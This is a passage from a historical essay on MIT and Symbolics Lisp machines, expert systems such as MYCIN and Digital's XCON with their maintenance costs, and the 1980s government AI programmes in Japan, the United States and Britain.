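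- **Instruction coding.** The Lisp compiler used only a small part of the PDP-10's instruction set and often needed several instructions for one simple Lisp operation. Instructions designed for Lisp would make programs shorter, so they would take up less memory and cause less traffic to and from the disk.

As an example of shorter code, Knight compiled a factorial function. It took 16 instructions (576 bits) on the PDP-10 and 10 instructions (160 bits) on the new machine. The designer picked this one tiny function himself, but most of the saving came from using 16-bit instructions instead of 36-bit ones, which applied to every program.

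Only the complaint about instructions is specific to Lisp. Any single-user computer with longer addresses would have resolved the other two, and by the mid-1980s several companies were selling such computers.

### Adding two values

The case for special hardware is easiest to see in a small operation. Suppose a program has to add *x* and *y*, and nobody has declared what they are. They could be small integers, fractions, integers too large for one word, or, through a mistake, lists. Suppose too that each word of memory includes a tag, a few bits that record the type of the value. On stock hardware, a straightforward compiler would produce something like this:

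1. Shift a copy of *x* until only its tag is left.
2. Compare the tag with the code for a small integer.
3. Jump to a slower, general routine if they differ.
4. Do the same three things for *y*.
5. Remove the tag from *x*, then from *y*.
6. Add.
7. Jump to the general routine if the sum is too big for one word.
8. Attach an integer tag to the sum.

That is about eleven instructions, of which one does the arithmetic. Clever compilers could use fewer. If the tag for small integers consists of zeros, for example, adding two tagged integers gives a correctly tagged sum, so no tags need to be removed or attached. Programmers could also declare types in advance or switch the checks off, but then a mistake could produce a wrong answer without warning.

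The Symbolics 3600 family, the best-known Lisp machines, did all of this with one instruction. Each word had 36 bits. Two of them described how lists were stored, and the other 34 held a value with its tag, either a 32-bit number with a 2-bit tag or a 28-bit address with a 6-bit tag. Moon (1987), in *Symbolics Architecture*, described what happened inside the processor when it reached an Add instruction. Several units worked at the same time:

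- The stack buffer, a small fast memory for the values in current use, supplied both operands.
- The integer unit added them as if both were integers, and tested whether the sum was too big.
- The floating-point unit, if the customer had bought one, began adding them as if both were fractional numbers.
- The tag processor checked what types they really were.
- Another part of the processor prepared the next instruction.

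If both values were small integers, the whole operation took one cycle, about 200 nanoseconds on the 3640 model. If not, the processor ignored the integer sum and either used the floating-point result, converted the operands to a common format, or called a Lisp function written for rarer kinds of number. Programs add small integers far more often than other kinds of number, so assuming that the values were small integers saved time overall.

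The overflow test mattered, as did the type check. Withington, a Symbolics employee, pointed out in the retrospective *The Lisp Machine* (1991) that adding 2,147,483,647 to itself could give −2 in C but gives 4,294,967,294 in Lisp.

David Moon, who had worked on the MIT machine before joining Symbolics, argued that this freed programmers from choosing between speed and safety. On ordinary computers, they left the checks on while developing a program and turned them off to make the finished version fast. Moon objected that ambitious programs are never finished enough for that to be safe. The tags required about 10 percent more main memory and 11 percent more disk space.

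Some of the best evidence of how much time the parallel check saved comes from a study of a different kind of processor. For *LISP on a Reduced-Instruction-Set-Processor* (1986), Peter Steenkiste and John Hennessy at Stanford moved a Lisp compiler to MIPS-X, an experimental chip that had only simple instructions and ran them very fast. They counted the instructions that eleven test programs executed in simulation. Their averages imply that about 22 percent of all instructions handled or checked tags. In one benchmark, the share was about 20 percent with full checking and 13 percent without it.

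A chip that handled tags without taking any extra time could therefore have run these programs only about 1.3 times as fast. The true gain was probably somewhat larger, because the count excludes the time spent calling the general routines that did some of the checking. Even so, the advantage was small enough that a faster ordinary chip could cancel it. Some later general-purpose processors also adopted the part of the idea that was easiest to implement, an instruction that adds two tagged integers and interrupts the program if either value is not an integer. Languages such as ML avoid the problem. As *Runtime Tags Aren't Necessary* explains, ML's compiler checks types before the program runs, so nearly all the tags can be removed.

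### Microcode, compact lists and garbage collection

MIT's first Lisp machines had little hardware specific to Lisp. The 1977 memo describes the processor, CONS, as "a very unspecialized machine", and *CADR* (Knight, Moon and colleagues, 1979) calls its successor, the CADR, general-purpose. Microcode suited these processors to Lisp. In a microcoded processor, each instruction of a compiled program starts a short routine of simpler steps, which the processor reads from a fast internal memory. Changing the routines lets the same circuits carry out a different set of instructions. Knight tested the CADR partly by making it imitate the Nova, a commercial minicomputer.

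CADR's designers included features that helped with Lisp. One microcode step could pick out any group of bits in a word, such as the tag, look it up in a table of 2,048 entries and jump to the right routine. If the value was of the usual type, the program continued without losing a cycle. MIT also planned to let users compile their own functions into microcode. The 1977 memo predicted speedups ranging from none to about 20 times. A shared computer could hardly have let users do this, because one user's microcode could have damaged everyone else's work.

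With the 3600, Symbolics moved more of the work from microcode into circuits. It gave special attention to function calls because Lisp programs consist of many small functions. Steenkiste and Hennessy found that about one instruction in twelve in Lisp programs on MIPS-X was a jump into or out of a function. The 3600 could call a function with one argument and return from it in fewer than 20 cycles, including checking that the function had received the right number of arguments.

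On all of these machines, a compiler first translated Lisp source code into compact instructions, so the hardware did not read the source directly. Guy Steele and Gerald Sussman, also at MIT, explored a more literal design. Their *Design of LISP-Based Processors* (1979) proposed computers whose instruction sets were based on Lisp.

On Lisp machines, longer addresses meant that a pair needed two words, one for each pointer, where the PDP-10 had used one. A list of four items, (A B C D), would have taken eight words. Cdr-coding saved the extra space by using two spare bits in each word to record where the rest of the list was. One code meant that the rest began in the next word, another that the list ended here, and a third that the next word held the address of the rest. The machine could store (A B C D) as four words in a row.

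Changing the list, for example by attaching something else after B, was difficult because there was no pointer to change. The system therefore created an ordinary two-word pair elsewhere and left a specially tagged forwarding address in B's old place. The machine automatically redirected any later reference from the old place to the new one. This took little extra time because the machine was checking the tag anyway.

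Garbage collection paused the original Lisp for several seconds at a time, and on a machine with 16 million words of address space the pauses could have grown to several minutes. MIT adopted a method by Henry Baker that spreads out the work. Whenever the program creates a pair, the collector copies a few of the objects still in use from an old area of memory to a new one. Once it has copied them all, it can reuse the old area.

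While this goes on, the program may fetch a pointer to an object that is still in the old area, so the system has to check every pointer it fetches. CADR's memory hardware looked up which area a fetched pointer led to, and a single microcode step could test both the area and the tag. Knight thought conventional processors could not do the same without a drastic loss of speed. The 1977 prototype did not yet have a garbage collector. Symbolics later focused collection on recently created objects, which are the most likely to become garbage.

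### The programming environment

People who used Lisp machines usually talk more about what it was like to program on them than about tags. At MIT, each user had a high-resolution screen, a keyboard and usually a mouse, an arrangement that owed much to Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. The processors stayed in a machine room because they were noisy. A programmer could change one function in the editor, compile it in a few seconds and carry on with the rest of the program still loaded. When something went wrong, the debugger showed which function had failed and its arguments.

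Nearly everything above the microcode was written in Lisp, including the editor, the compiler and most of what would be called the operating system on other computers. According to its October 1985 technical summary, Symbolics supplied over half a million lines of system code with the basic product, much of it as source that customers could read and reuse (Symbolics, 1985).

MIT's team reported in 1977 that they could write and debug new features much faster on the Lisp machine than on the PDP-10. The report seems credible, but they were judging their own system, and the claim is harder to test than a benchmark. Dan Weinreb, a founder of Symbolics, still wished he had a Lisp machine about two decades after leaving the company, while working on an airline reservation system in Lisp.

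### From CONS to the Explorer

Richard Greenblatt, Jack Holloway and Knight started the MIT project in the summer of 1974, in a laboratory that DARPA helped fund. Knight described the first processor that November in a draft memo, *CONS* (Knight, 1974). CONS and its successor, CADR, took their names from Lisp operations. By December 1978 four CADRs were running at MIT and six more were under construction.

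| Machine | Maker | Date | Main features |
|---|---|---|---|
| CONS | MIT | Running in 1976 | 24-bit addresses, Lisp in microcode |
| CADR | MIT | 1978 | Improved CONS, the basis of the first commercial models |
| 1100 series | Xerox | From 1979 | Ran Interlisp, a rival dialect |
| LM-2 | Symbolics | 1981 | CADR, repackaged for reliability |
| 3600 | Symbolics | 1983 | New design with 28-bit addresses and parallel type checks |
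| Lambda | Lisp Machines Inc. (LMI) | 1983 | Compatible with CADR, could hold several processors |
| Explorer | Texas Instruments | Mid-1980s | Developed from the Lambda under licence |

The 3600 came out a year later than planned, according to the Centre for Computing History's *Symbolics 3620* page. The Computer History Museum's *LMI Lambda* entry gives 1986 for the Lambda, but this must be too late, since *Lisp Machines Come Out Of The Lab* (Creeger, 1983) already described it.

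Xerox's machines did not descend from MIT's. Xerox used the same hardware with different software for its Star office computer and for the programming language Smalltalk, another example of how whether a computer was a Lisp machine could depend largely on its software. Symbolics had installed more than 1,500 systems by autumn 1985, and all makers together had produced perhaps 7,000 Lisp machines by 1988.

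### The split at MIT

Two of the companies in the table, Symbolics and LMI, grew out of the same laboratory. By 1979 other institutions clearly wanted CADRs, and the group argued about how to sell them. Greenblatt wanted a company without outside investors, with himself in charge, while Russell Noftsker, who later ran Symbolics, wanted to raise venture capital. Most of the group sided with Noftsker, and Symbolics began in 1980. Greenblatt founded LMI, with early orders from the computer company Control Data.

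Richard Stallman, an MIT programmer who later founded the free software movement, joined neither company. In his account, Symbolics betrayed Greenblatt, hired away all the laboratory's programmers and left it helpless. Stallman also objected that Symbolics let MIT run its improved software but did not let MIT add the improvements to its own system. He spent 1982 and 1983 writing his own versions of the new features so that Symbolics would not have a monopoly on the laboratory's machines.

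Weinreb, in *Rebuttal to Stallman's Story About The Formation of Symbolics and LMI*, denied nearly all of this. He called Greenblatt's plan unrealistic because a hardware manufacturer needs capital, and wrote that the others doubted Greenblatt could run a company. He said that the limit on sharing software was part of MIT's licence, and that LMI had signed the same one. He also accused Stallman of looking at Symbolics's code, which Stallman said he had avoided. Weinreb added that Stallman's copying made no difference to the business because Symbolics rarely competed with LMI for a sale.

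Sources disagree on how many people left the AI laboratory for Symbolics. Weinreb's list of 20 founders includes four full-time staff and one half-time member of the laboratory. Phillips (1999), in *If It Works, It's Not AI*, a thesis on AI companies, counted 14. Part of the gap depends on whom the count includes. Four more founders came from other parts of MIT, and Weinreb and a colleague had left the laboratory for other jobs before Symbolics existed. Adding these six brings the total to only 11.

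Both men had a stake in the dispute, but their accounts agree more than their tone suggests. Both say that the group broke up over how to commercialise the machine, that leading developers left for Symbolics, that Symbolics did not let MIT pass on its improvements, and that Stallman reproduced many of them. Weinreb's best point is that a single company would have hired the same people. In saying so, he concedes that the laboratory would have lost its developers whoever sold the machine. Five people could be a small number for a company but still a heavy loss for a small group of programmers.

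### How fast were they?

The first comparison, in 1977, used MIT's prototype. LUNAR ran about three times as fast on the prototype as in MIT's Lisp on an early PDP-10, while Macsyma ran at about the same speed. The PDP-10 times left out delays caused by other users, which biased the test in that machine's favour.

Richard Gabriel at Stanford ran the main independent study from 1981 to 1984. Gabriel, in *Performance and Evaluation of Lisp Systems* (1985), gathered a common set of test programs and had the developers of each Lisp run them. Some protested that the tests were unfair, and one administrator closed Gabriel's computer account on suspicion of industrial espionage. The best-known test, Tak, is a short function that calls itself 63,609 times and does little but compare and subtract small integers. These are some of the times collected at Stanford:

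| System | Date of listing | Seconds for Tak |
|---|---|---|
| MIT CADR | 1982 | 3.1 |
| Symbolics LM-2 | 1982 | 2.9 |
| Symbolics 3600 | March 1983 | 0.59 |
| PDP-10 (later, faster model), types declared | June 1983 | 0.56 |
| Xerox Dorado | February 1983 | 0.53 |
| Cray-1 supercomputer | 1982 | 0.05 |

On the Tak benchmark, the 3600 was about five times as fast as the CADR and roughly level with the most powerful type of PDP-10. That was impressive for a single-user computer, since the PDP-10's time is for a machine with no other users competing for it. But Tak is a poor guide to performance on large programs, because it involves almost no garbage collection or disk traffic. Moon complained that the whole set of benchmarks represented Lisp as it was in 1970, and so missed most of what his company's machines did well.

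Moon published his own figures in 1987, with a warning not to take them very seriously. On Boyer, a theorem-proving test from Gabriel's set, the Symbolics 3640 was 1.75 times as fast as a VAX 11/780, a popular minicomputer, when the VAX ran the faster of two Lisps. It was 3.9 times as fast when the VAX ran the slower one, so the choice of compiler mattered more than the choice of machine. On a Fortran test, the VAX was 1.8 times as fast as the 3640. The 3640 was also 2.1 times as fast as Motorola's 68020, a mass-produced chip of the kind used in workstations.

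In that last comparison, Moon had scaled the 68020's result down from 16 to 10 megahertz, to compare designs rather than clock speeds. At the 68020's full speed, the 3640 would have been only about 1.3 times as fast. The 68020 had its safety checks off, which was a real disadvantage compared with the Symbolics machine, but one that many buyers could accept.

Moon admitted that ordinary processors would always be a couple of years ahead in raw speed and price because they sold in much larger numbers. But he expected Symbolics's software to stay a couple of years ahead of the software for ordinary computers. That software was improving too. During Gabriel's four-year study, some Lisp systems became two or three times as fast overall, mostly because their developers improved their compilers after seeing the published results.

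## Expert systems and the cost of maintaining them

Companies bought Lisp machines largely to build and run expert systems, so the hardware makers' success depended on whether those programs were worth the money. Many customers got a prototype working within months, but keeping it correct afterwards was harder and took more skilled people than they had planned for.

### Rules, facts and an inference engine

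An expert system has three main parts. Production rules hold the specialist knowledge in the form "if these conditions hold, draw this conclusion or take this action". A store of facts, also called working memory, holds the details of the current case and any conclusions reached so far. The inference engine is a general procedure that compares the rules with the facts and applies those that match.

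An expert system's inference engine contains nothing about medicine or machinery, so programmers can change the rules without touching it. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, used a payroll program to illustrate the benefit. An ordinary payroll program also contains knowledge of tax, but its code fixes how the computer uses that knowledge. If the tax rules were stored explicitly, a user could also ask how two more deductions would change the tax due.

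Suppose that a small system diagnoses cars that will not start. Its second rule comes from teaching slides by the University of Hamburg, and the others are in the same style:

1. If the headlights come on, the battery is good.
2. If the battery is good, the fuel gauge reads above zero and the fuel filter is clean, the fault is in the ignition.
3. If the fault is in the ignition and the spark plugs are worn, replace the spark plugs.
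4. If the headlights do not come on, charge the battery.

**Forward chaining** starts from the data. A driver reports that the headlights work, the gauge reads half full, the filter is clean and the plugs are worn. At first only rule 1 matches, so the engine adds "the battery is good" to the facts. Rule 2 now matches, and the engine adds "the fault is in the ignition". Rule 3 then matches, and the system recommends new spark plugs. When several rules match at once, the engine needs a policy for choosing between them. Some engines choose the rule that matches more of the facts, on the assumption that it is more specialised.

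**Backward chaining** starts from a goal, such as finding out whether to replace the spark plugs. Only rule 3 leads to that advice, so the engine takes the rule's two conditions as new goals. It can ask the driver about the plugs. To establish an ignition fault, it needs rule 2, and to establish that the battery is good, it needs rule 1, so it asks about the headlights. The program asks only about what is relevant to the goal.

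If the fuel gauge is stuck at half and the tank is empty, every rule still works as its programmer intended, and the system recommends new spark plugs without indicating any uncertainty. The plugs are worn, so the advice looks sensible, but replacing them will not start the car. A mechanic would soon suspect the gauge, because mechanics know that gauges break.

The programmer can repair rule 2 by adding the condition that the gauge works. The system then cannot diagnose an ignition fault for any driver who has not tested the gauge, so this one unforeseen case also requires a rule for testing gauges, and perhaps another for drivers who cannot do the test.

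### From DENDRAL to an empty shell

Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford professor who had studied under Herbert Simon, led the work that made this design popular. He and the Nobel laureate Joshua Lederberg began with DENDRAL, which worked out a chemical compound's structure from its formula and its mass spectrum, a record of the masses of the fragments into which its molecules break. DENDRAL generated possible structures and tested them against the data. Bobrow and colleagues note that the knowledge needed to read spectra hardly changed, so DENDRAL's programmers could write much of the chemistry directly into Lisp procedures.

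Feigenbaum's group then built MYCIN, which diagnosed blood infections and recommended antibiotics, and stored its medical knowledge as separate rules. According to one rule, which Phillips quotes in English, there is "suggestive evidence" for the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* if a patient has serious burns and meningitis that may be bacterial, and the stained culture showed no organisms. Many MYCIN rules led to such qualified conclusions because doctors must often choose a treatment before the laboratory has identified the cause.

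MYCIN's recommendations were about as accurate as those of physicians, but Bobrow and colleagues called it a shallow system because it had no model of how the body works or how diseases cause symptoms. Its rules linked symptoms to diseases in short chains, as rules for diagnosing a car link headlight problems to the battery.

EMYCIN, the next step, kept MYCIN's reasoning machinery but left out its medical knowledge. Programmers call such a program a shell. A knowledge engineer interviewed experts, turned their answers into rules, loaded the rules into the shell and ran test cases. When an answer was wrong, the engineer traced the chain of rules that had produced it and asked the expert what to change.

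Feigenbaum claimed that a few hundred well-chosen rules were enough to match the decisions of a highly capable professional. According to Haigh in Communications of the ACM, Feigenbaum still says so. Most commercial systems were about this size. Software Memories' *AI memories*, a recollection of the industry, describes thousands of rules as a real test of a shell's performance and says few systems were that complex. MYCIN and Authorizer's Assistant are good evidence for the claim. Authorizer's Assistant helped American Express decide whether to approve card purchases, and its first prototype had 520 rules and took six months to build. But the claim is about how well a system performs when its builders finish it, and the most famous expert system in industry grew beyond a few hundred rules.

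### XCON at Digital

Digital Equipment Corporation let its customers choose from long lists of components, so nearly every computer it sold was different. Employees called technical editors checked each order for missing or incompatible parts and drew diagrams showing where everything went. Digital had tried and failed three times to automate the job with ordinary programs.

In December 1978 John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University offered to try an expert system. The manager responsible doubted that it would work and would not pay for it, so McDermott began with a prototype for one model, the VAX-11/780. He called the program R1, and Digital later renamed it XCON. In *The Formative Years*, McDermott recalled that the prototype took about three months of one person's work and had some 250 rules. A typical rule had eight conditions. One rule, in outline, was that if the program was placing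 circuit boards, had picked one that connects terminals and had found enough free slots for it, it should next check for panel space.

McDermott guessed that the prototype had about half the knowledge it needed, but it turned out to have a third. By September 1979 it had 750 rules, with twice as many for special situations as for the basic task. That autumn six experts checked XCON's work on 50 recent orders, spending eight hours on the first one. They found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix, and recommended that Digital start using the program.

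Before XCON went into regular use, it had been tested on 50 orders, a tiny sample of the possible ones. Between May and December 1980, factory staff reported problems with about 40 percent of the orders it processed, although many people had expected it to get at least 90 percent right. About a fifth of the reports were misunderstandings by the person reporting, but the rest were real errors in the rules, the component descriptions or the order data.

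The factories also had requirements that nobody had specified. About a fifth of orders were incomplete, and XCON filled in the missing parts, which was one of the main reasons for building it. The plant could not use the completed configurations, because it assembled what it could while someone asked the customer about the rest. McDermott's group had to make the program configure these orders a second time without the added parts.

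| Date | Rules in XCON | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | 250 | Prototype for simple orders |
| September 1979 | 750 | Special cases and more components |
| Mid-1980 | 500 | Complete rewrite to remove redundancy |
| December 1980 | 850 | Floor layouts, customers' special requirements and corrections |
| 1984 | 2,500 | All VAX-11 models made in the United States |
| 1986 | 3,500 | The more complicated PDP-11 family |
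| 1987 | 6,200 | About half the rules now changing every year |

Haigh gives 480 configuration rules for the first release. That count probably leaves out rules for internal tasks, such as fetching component descriptions from the database.

By 1986 XCON was a success by most standards. Over 50 person-years of work had gone into it, and it configured more than 97 percent of Digital's VAX-11 orders. Bobrow and colleagues broke down about 2,500 of the rules added since the original system. Roughly half refined or corrected its existing knowledge, about 35 percent covered new types of computer, and 15 percent extended the task itself, for example to laying out cables. Errors therefore account for only part of the growth, since XCON also had to change whenever Digital's products did.

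Digital's expert system had 6,200 rules, and about half of them changed each year, so staff were altering about 60 rules a week. They found the system increasingly difficult to change, and the company developed a new rule language, RIME, to rebuild it in.

The staff needed training too. In *R1 And Beyond*, an inside account of Digital's experience, Stephen Polit wrote that most of the engineers who took over XCON knew little about AI and none knew the language it was written in, so they needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon. Digital later set up a fourteen-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship. Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system. By 1989 Digital had 59 technical staff maintaining its internal expert systems, according to Haigh, who cites the company's own account of the first ten years, *Expert systems for configuration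 at Digital*.

### How much XCON saved

Estimates of the savings vary. The highest is Digital's own. According to Haigh, the company boasted that XCON and a related system saved more than $40 million a year. Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, a teaching page, gives $25 million a year for XCON alone but names no source. Other accounts give $40 million over six years, or less than $7 million a year. That could be a total for the early years, when XCON handled fewer orders, or someone may have mistaken Digital's annual figure for a six-year total.

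In earlier papers by people close to the work, Polit gave no figure for the savings, and Bobrow and colleagues wrote only of a "significant monetary advantage", which came from faster and more accurate orders, since customers paid once their machines were working. Only Digital had the data to calculate the savings, and it had reasons to estimate them generously. It sold computers to AI developers, and in 1984 it had bought a tenth of the Carnegie Group, a company McDermott had helped to found.

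Whether expert systems look worthwhile depends partly on which estimate of Digital's savings is used. If each of the 59 maintainers cost Digital $100,000 a year, a rough guess for salary and overheads, maintenance cost about $6 million a year. That was an excellent investment if XCON saved $25 million or $40 million a year, but it would have used up nearly all of a $7 million saving. The higher estimates seem more likely, because Digital went on extending XCON for a decade and built related systems. Even so, Digital was an unusually favourable case. It had a long relationship with AI laboratories, made the computers that the program ran on, and processed tens of thousands of similar orders.

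### Brittleness and knowledge acquisition

XCON's early errors and the stuck fuel gauge both show brittleness, the weakness that had limited SHRDLU. It was damaging in practice because the system usually gave no warning. Bobrow and colleagues observed that the rules in systems like MYCIN often did not include the limits on when they applied, so a user could not tell whether an answer came from rules that suited the case or from rules the case only happened to match.

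The obvious fix was to add the missing knowledge, but it was hard to get from experts. This work was called knowledge acquisition, and it became known as the field's bottleneck. McDermott found that experts mentioned much of what they knew only when they saw the program make a mistake. For two parts of the configuration task, they swore they had told him everything relevant, so he wrote those parts as fixed Lisp routines. The experts had left things out, and his group later replaced the routines with rules.

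Sometimes no single expert had all the knowledge a system needed. Xerox built a system called Pride to help engineers design the mechanisms that move paper through copiers. Its developers found that engineers specialised in different ways of moving paper, and that some could produce plausible designs but could not analyse whether they would work. The developers therefore combined the knowledge of several people and left the final decisions to the engineer using the system.

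Expert systems also could not learn. XCON had processed 80,000 orders by 1986, but it improved only when a person noticed an error, worked out its cause and edited the rules. *Implications for AI Research* (Senator, 2026), which compares the expert systems boom with the present one, lists this inability among the main reasons people came to see the technology as a failure, since the world the rules describe keeps changing.

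According to *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research* (Richards, 2009), early developers of expert systems expected thorough analysis at the start to produce a complete model, and gave maintenance little thought. Ripple Down Rules were one response. When the system gets a case wrong, the expert attaches an exception to the rule responsible, and the exception applies only where that rule would have applied. This keeps a correction from disturbing the rest of the system, though someone still has to notice the error.

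Doug Lenat's Cyc project, which began in the early 1980s, was a far more ambitious attempt at a solution. It set out to encode common sense by hand, so that programs would have general knowledge to fall back on when their special rules failed. Lenat estimated that this would take about 2,000 person-years, and the original schedule was ten years. In 1989 the team expected to need another five, and in 1999 Phillips heard estimates of about ten more. Cyc eventually grew to 30 million rules but did not give ordinary expert systems the common sense they lacked.

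### Why shells sold badly

Four companies dominated the American market for expert system shells, and the press called them the Gang of Four. Feigenbaum co-founded two of them, IntelliCorp and Teknowledge.

| Company and founding year | Shell | Original form | Later versions | What became of the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference (1979) | ART | Lisp, on Symbolics machines | PCs, IBM mainframes and VAX computers by 1989 | Split in 1995; one half kept the name until its sale in 1999 |
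| IntelliCorp (1980) | KEE | Lisp, on Symbolics and Xerox machines | Sun workstations, then powerful PCs in 1988 | Left expert systems in the 1990s; sold its assets in 2019 |
| Teknowledge (1981) | M.1 and S.1 | Lisp and Prolog, a language based on logic | C, announced at the end of 1985 | Merged with a manufacturing software firm around 1988; closed between 2007 and 2010 |
| Carnegie Group (1983) | Knowledge Craft | Lisp | Digital and Hewlett-Packard workstations by 1986 | Logica, a British firm, bought it in 1998 |

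Senator argues that shells failed because they came without any knowledge, and acquiring and representing knowledge was the main cost of an expert system. Customers wanted a product that already contained the rules for their business. Phillips, who interviewed many of the industry's founders and staff, adds that shells were complex tools, designed by and for the best programmers from a few leading universities. A typical corporate computing department needed a great deal of help to use them.

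Companies that sold expert-system software came to rely on consulting. In the second half of 1985, services brought in half of Teknowledge's revenue and software a quarter. Custom work made up 90 percent of the Carnegie Group's revenue in 1986. At Inference, all the profit between 1988 and 1990 came from consulting. IntelliCorp tried to train its customers, but its own engineers built or closely helped build most of the successful systems that used its KEE software. Venture capitalists had invested in the hope of selling the same software many times, but a consulting firm can grow only by hiring more people.

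Cheaper competitors then took much of the limited market. KEE cost about $60,000 and Teknowledge's M.1 about $12,000, but by 1988 Paperback Software was selling a shell called VP-Expert for $99. Teknowledge sued, claiming that VP-Expert was too similar to its own product. Teknowledge's customers also had trouble upgrading, because rules written for M.1 would not run on S.1, the company's larger and more expensive shell.

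Companies that bought expert systems were more optimistic than those that sold them. Expert Systems Strategies, a trade newsletter, reported in its review of 1989 that companies using the technology had been growing more confident for three years. They had built a few systems and found that they worked. Most corporate computing departments were still sceptical, but less so once products became available for mainframes, the large central computers they already had.

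### How much expert systems depended on Lisp

Phillips thinks the companies selling expert-system shells had "handcuffed themselves" to Lisp. Few businesses had Lisp programmers, and hiring them was expensive. An expert system also needed data from the business's other programs, which were written in other languages, so someone had to build the connections. NASA, Inference's first customer, wanted to use the company's shell, ART, in Mission Control, but ART ran on a Lisp machine and NASA needed it on PCs. NASA wrote an imitation, CLIPS, and licensed it cheaply to others.

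Expert systems did not require Lisp. XCON's rules were written in OPS, a language that McDermott's colleagues had first implemented in Lisp. On a VAX, the Lisp version took about 15 minutes of computing time to configure an average order. Digital rewrote OPS in Bliss, one of its own programming languages, and tests suggested that the new version would take about a minute and a half. Schlumberger, an oil-services company, built the Dipmeter Advisor to help interpret measurements from oil wells. The first version, in Lisp and Fortran, was too slow for the experts it was supposed to help, and the company had to rebuild it.

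Lisp was more useful than Bliss during development. Even after the move to Bliss, Digital's programmers reportedly made their changes in the Lisp version, which had better debugging tools, and then transferred them. Bobrow and colleagues suggested in 1986 that cheap Lisp machines might have made the rewrite unnecessary, because customers could have run the finished system on the same kind of computer its developers used. Within a few years, makers of expert system shells were instead moving their products to the computers customers already had.

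Leaving Lisp did not solve the four companies' problems, which is evidence against treating the language as the main cause. Teknowledge was the first to switch to C, and in 1988 it lost $10 million on revenue of $14 million. IntelliCorp kept KEE in Lisp and in 1989 made almost $1 million, its last profit. Lisp made expert systems harder to sell and to connect to other software, but a shell written in C still came without rules, and customers still had to find people to write and maintain them.

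### What became of the early systems

The best evidence on how long expert systems lasted comes from Gill (1995), in *Early Expert-Systems*. Gill started from a catalogue of commercial applications compiled in 1987, traced an important subset of them by telephone and collected detailed information about each. By 1992, most had fallen into disuse or been abandoned, while about a third were still thriving.

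Gill concluded that the most significant reasons so many systems had short lives seemed to be managerial, rather than poor technical performance or failure to meet economic goals. Users did not accept the system, its developers left, the company struggled to move from development to maintenance, or priorities changed. SeatAdvisor, which Northwest Orient Airlines was building with KEE to get the highest possible price for each seat, is an example of changed priorities. Northwest merged with Republic Airlines partway through the project, and the merged company stopped it as a distraction.

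Managerial and technical causes are harder to separate than this suggests. A company loses a system when its developers leave only if nobody else can easily understand and change the rules, which is a technical weakness as well as a staffing problem. Digital avoided such losses by training replacements for a year at a time. Gill's respondents may also have preferred to blame reorganisations rather than their own designs. Without a comparison group of ordinary business programs from the same years, it is impossible to tell whether a five-year survival rate of one third was unusually low.

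The results of other surveys depend heavily on where the researcher looked. *A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* found published accounts of 440 systems in use, many of which had cut tasks from days to hours or minutes. But companies seldom publish accounts of their failures, and an article written soon after a system's launch does not show whether anyone was still using it five years later. *The use of expert systems in business transformation* surveyed British organisations directly and found that they made very little use of expert systems, often for routine work.

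## Government programmes in Japan, Britain and the United States

Governments returned to AI in the early 1980s, as companies were buying their first expert systems. Japan announced its plans first, and officials in Britain and the United States used them to justify programmes of their own. The American programme, Strategic Computing, was the largest, and its managers wanted expert systems far bigger and faster than any company had built.

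### Japan's Fifth Generation

In October 1981 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry announced a ten-year project to build a "fifth generation" of computers with human-like intelligence. Earlier generations had run on vacuum tubes, transistors, integrated circuits and finally chips that held a whole processor. According to Roland and Shiman's *Strategic Computing* (2002), a history of the American response, DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, thought the Japanese mainly wanted machines that could translate, because the language barrier put them at a disadvantage in dealing with the West.

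The project's researchers chose logic programming instead of Lisp. A logic programmer writes down facts and rules, and the system searches for the deductions that answer a question, much as a backward-chaining expert system does. For example, from the rule that a computer with more than eight disk drives needs a second cabinet and the fact that a customer has ordered ten drives, Prolog, the best-known logic language, can deduce that the customer needs a second cabinet. A Lisp programmer would also have to write the search procedure, or buy a shell that contained one.

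*Aim of the Project*, the project's own summary, calls "logical inference using knowledgebases" the central function of future computing. The researchers also chose logic programming because, according to *Research and development*, they hoped it would unify computer science, since the same notation could describe computer hardware, the meaning of programs and the contents of databases. They developed a language from Prolog to do the job that machine code does in an ordinary computer, and designed hardware to run it.

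By 1992 researchers in Japan's Fifth Generation Computer Project had built five models of a "parallel inference machine", which divided deduction among many processors, 512 in one model. The IPSJ Computer Museum, run by Japan's computing society, calls the system the fastest and largest of its time for processing knowledge, and gives the cost as about ¥54 billion over 11 years. Ishikawa's *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (1993) converts this to $417 million. That implies 130 yen to the dollar, but the yen was much weaker in the project's early years, so the dollar cost at the time was lower.

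Japan's Fifth Generation project produced working parallel computers and employed about 100 young engineers. It did not produce machines with human-like intelligence, and no large market for logic machines followed. The project had in effect tried special hardware for an AI language other than Lisp, so its commercial failure is a reason not to blame the American collapse on Lisp itself.

### Selling the threat

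Edward Feigenbaum, the Stanford pioneer of expert systems, visited Japan and then wrote *The Fifth Generation* (1983) with the writer Pamela McCorduck. They argued that Japan was about to dominate AI, as it had other technologies invented in America. Feigenbaum told a House of Representatives committee that "the era of reasoning machines is inevitable" and recommended DARPA as one of the agencies that could respond.

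According to Roland and Shiman, computer scientists mocked Feigenbaum as "chicken little", but Congress took him seriously. In April 1983 Anthony Battista, a senior staff member of the House Armed Services Committee, told Cooper that DARPA seemed indifferent to the Japanese threat. Cooper had asked for $50 million to start Strategic Computing, and Battista recommended spending much more.

Cooper and Robert Kahn, the head of DARPA's computing office, had seen the Japanese project and thought it was far behind American work and on the wrong path, but they used the argument anyway. "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies," Cooper admitted later. Feigenbaum also had an interest in the outcome. DARPA had long paid for his research, and his companies, IntelliCorp and Teknowledge, both won Strategic Computing contracts.

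Fear of Japan did more to sell the American programme than to start it. Kahn had taken over the computing office in 1979 determined to reverse the cuts of the 1970s, and by 1982 its budget had already recovered to $82 million. That was not enough to pay for what he wanted next, and fear of Japan helped persuade Congress to provide the rest.

### Alvey and MCC

Britain responded to Japan with the Alvey programme, which began in 1983 and ran for about five years. The government contributed £200 million of a planned £350 million, and industry was to pay the rest. Alvey covered chips, software engineering and user interface design as well as AI, which its organisers called "intelligent knowledge-based systems". It brought substantial public money back to British AI a decade after the Lighthill report.

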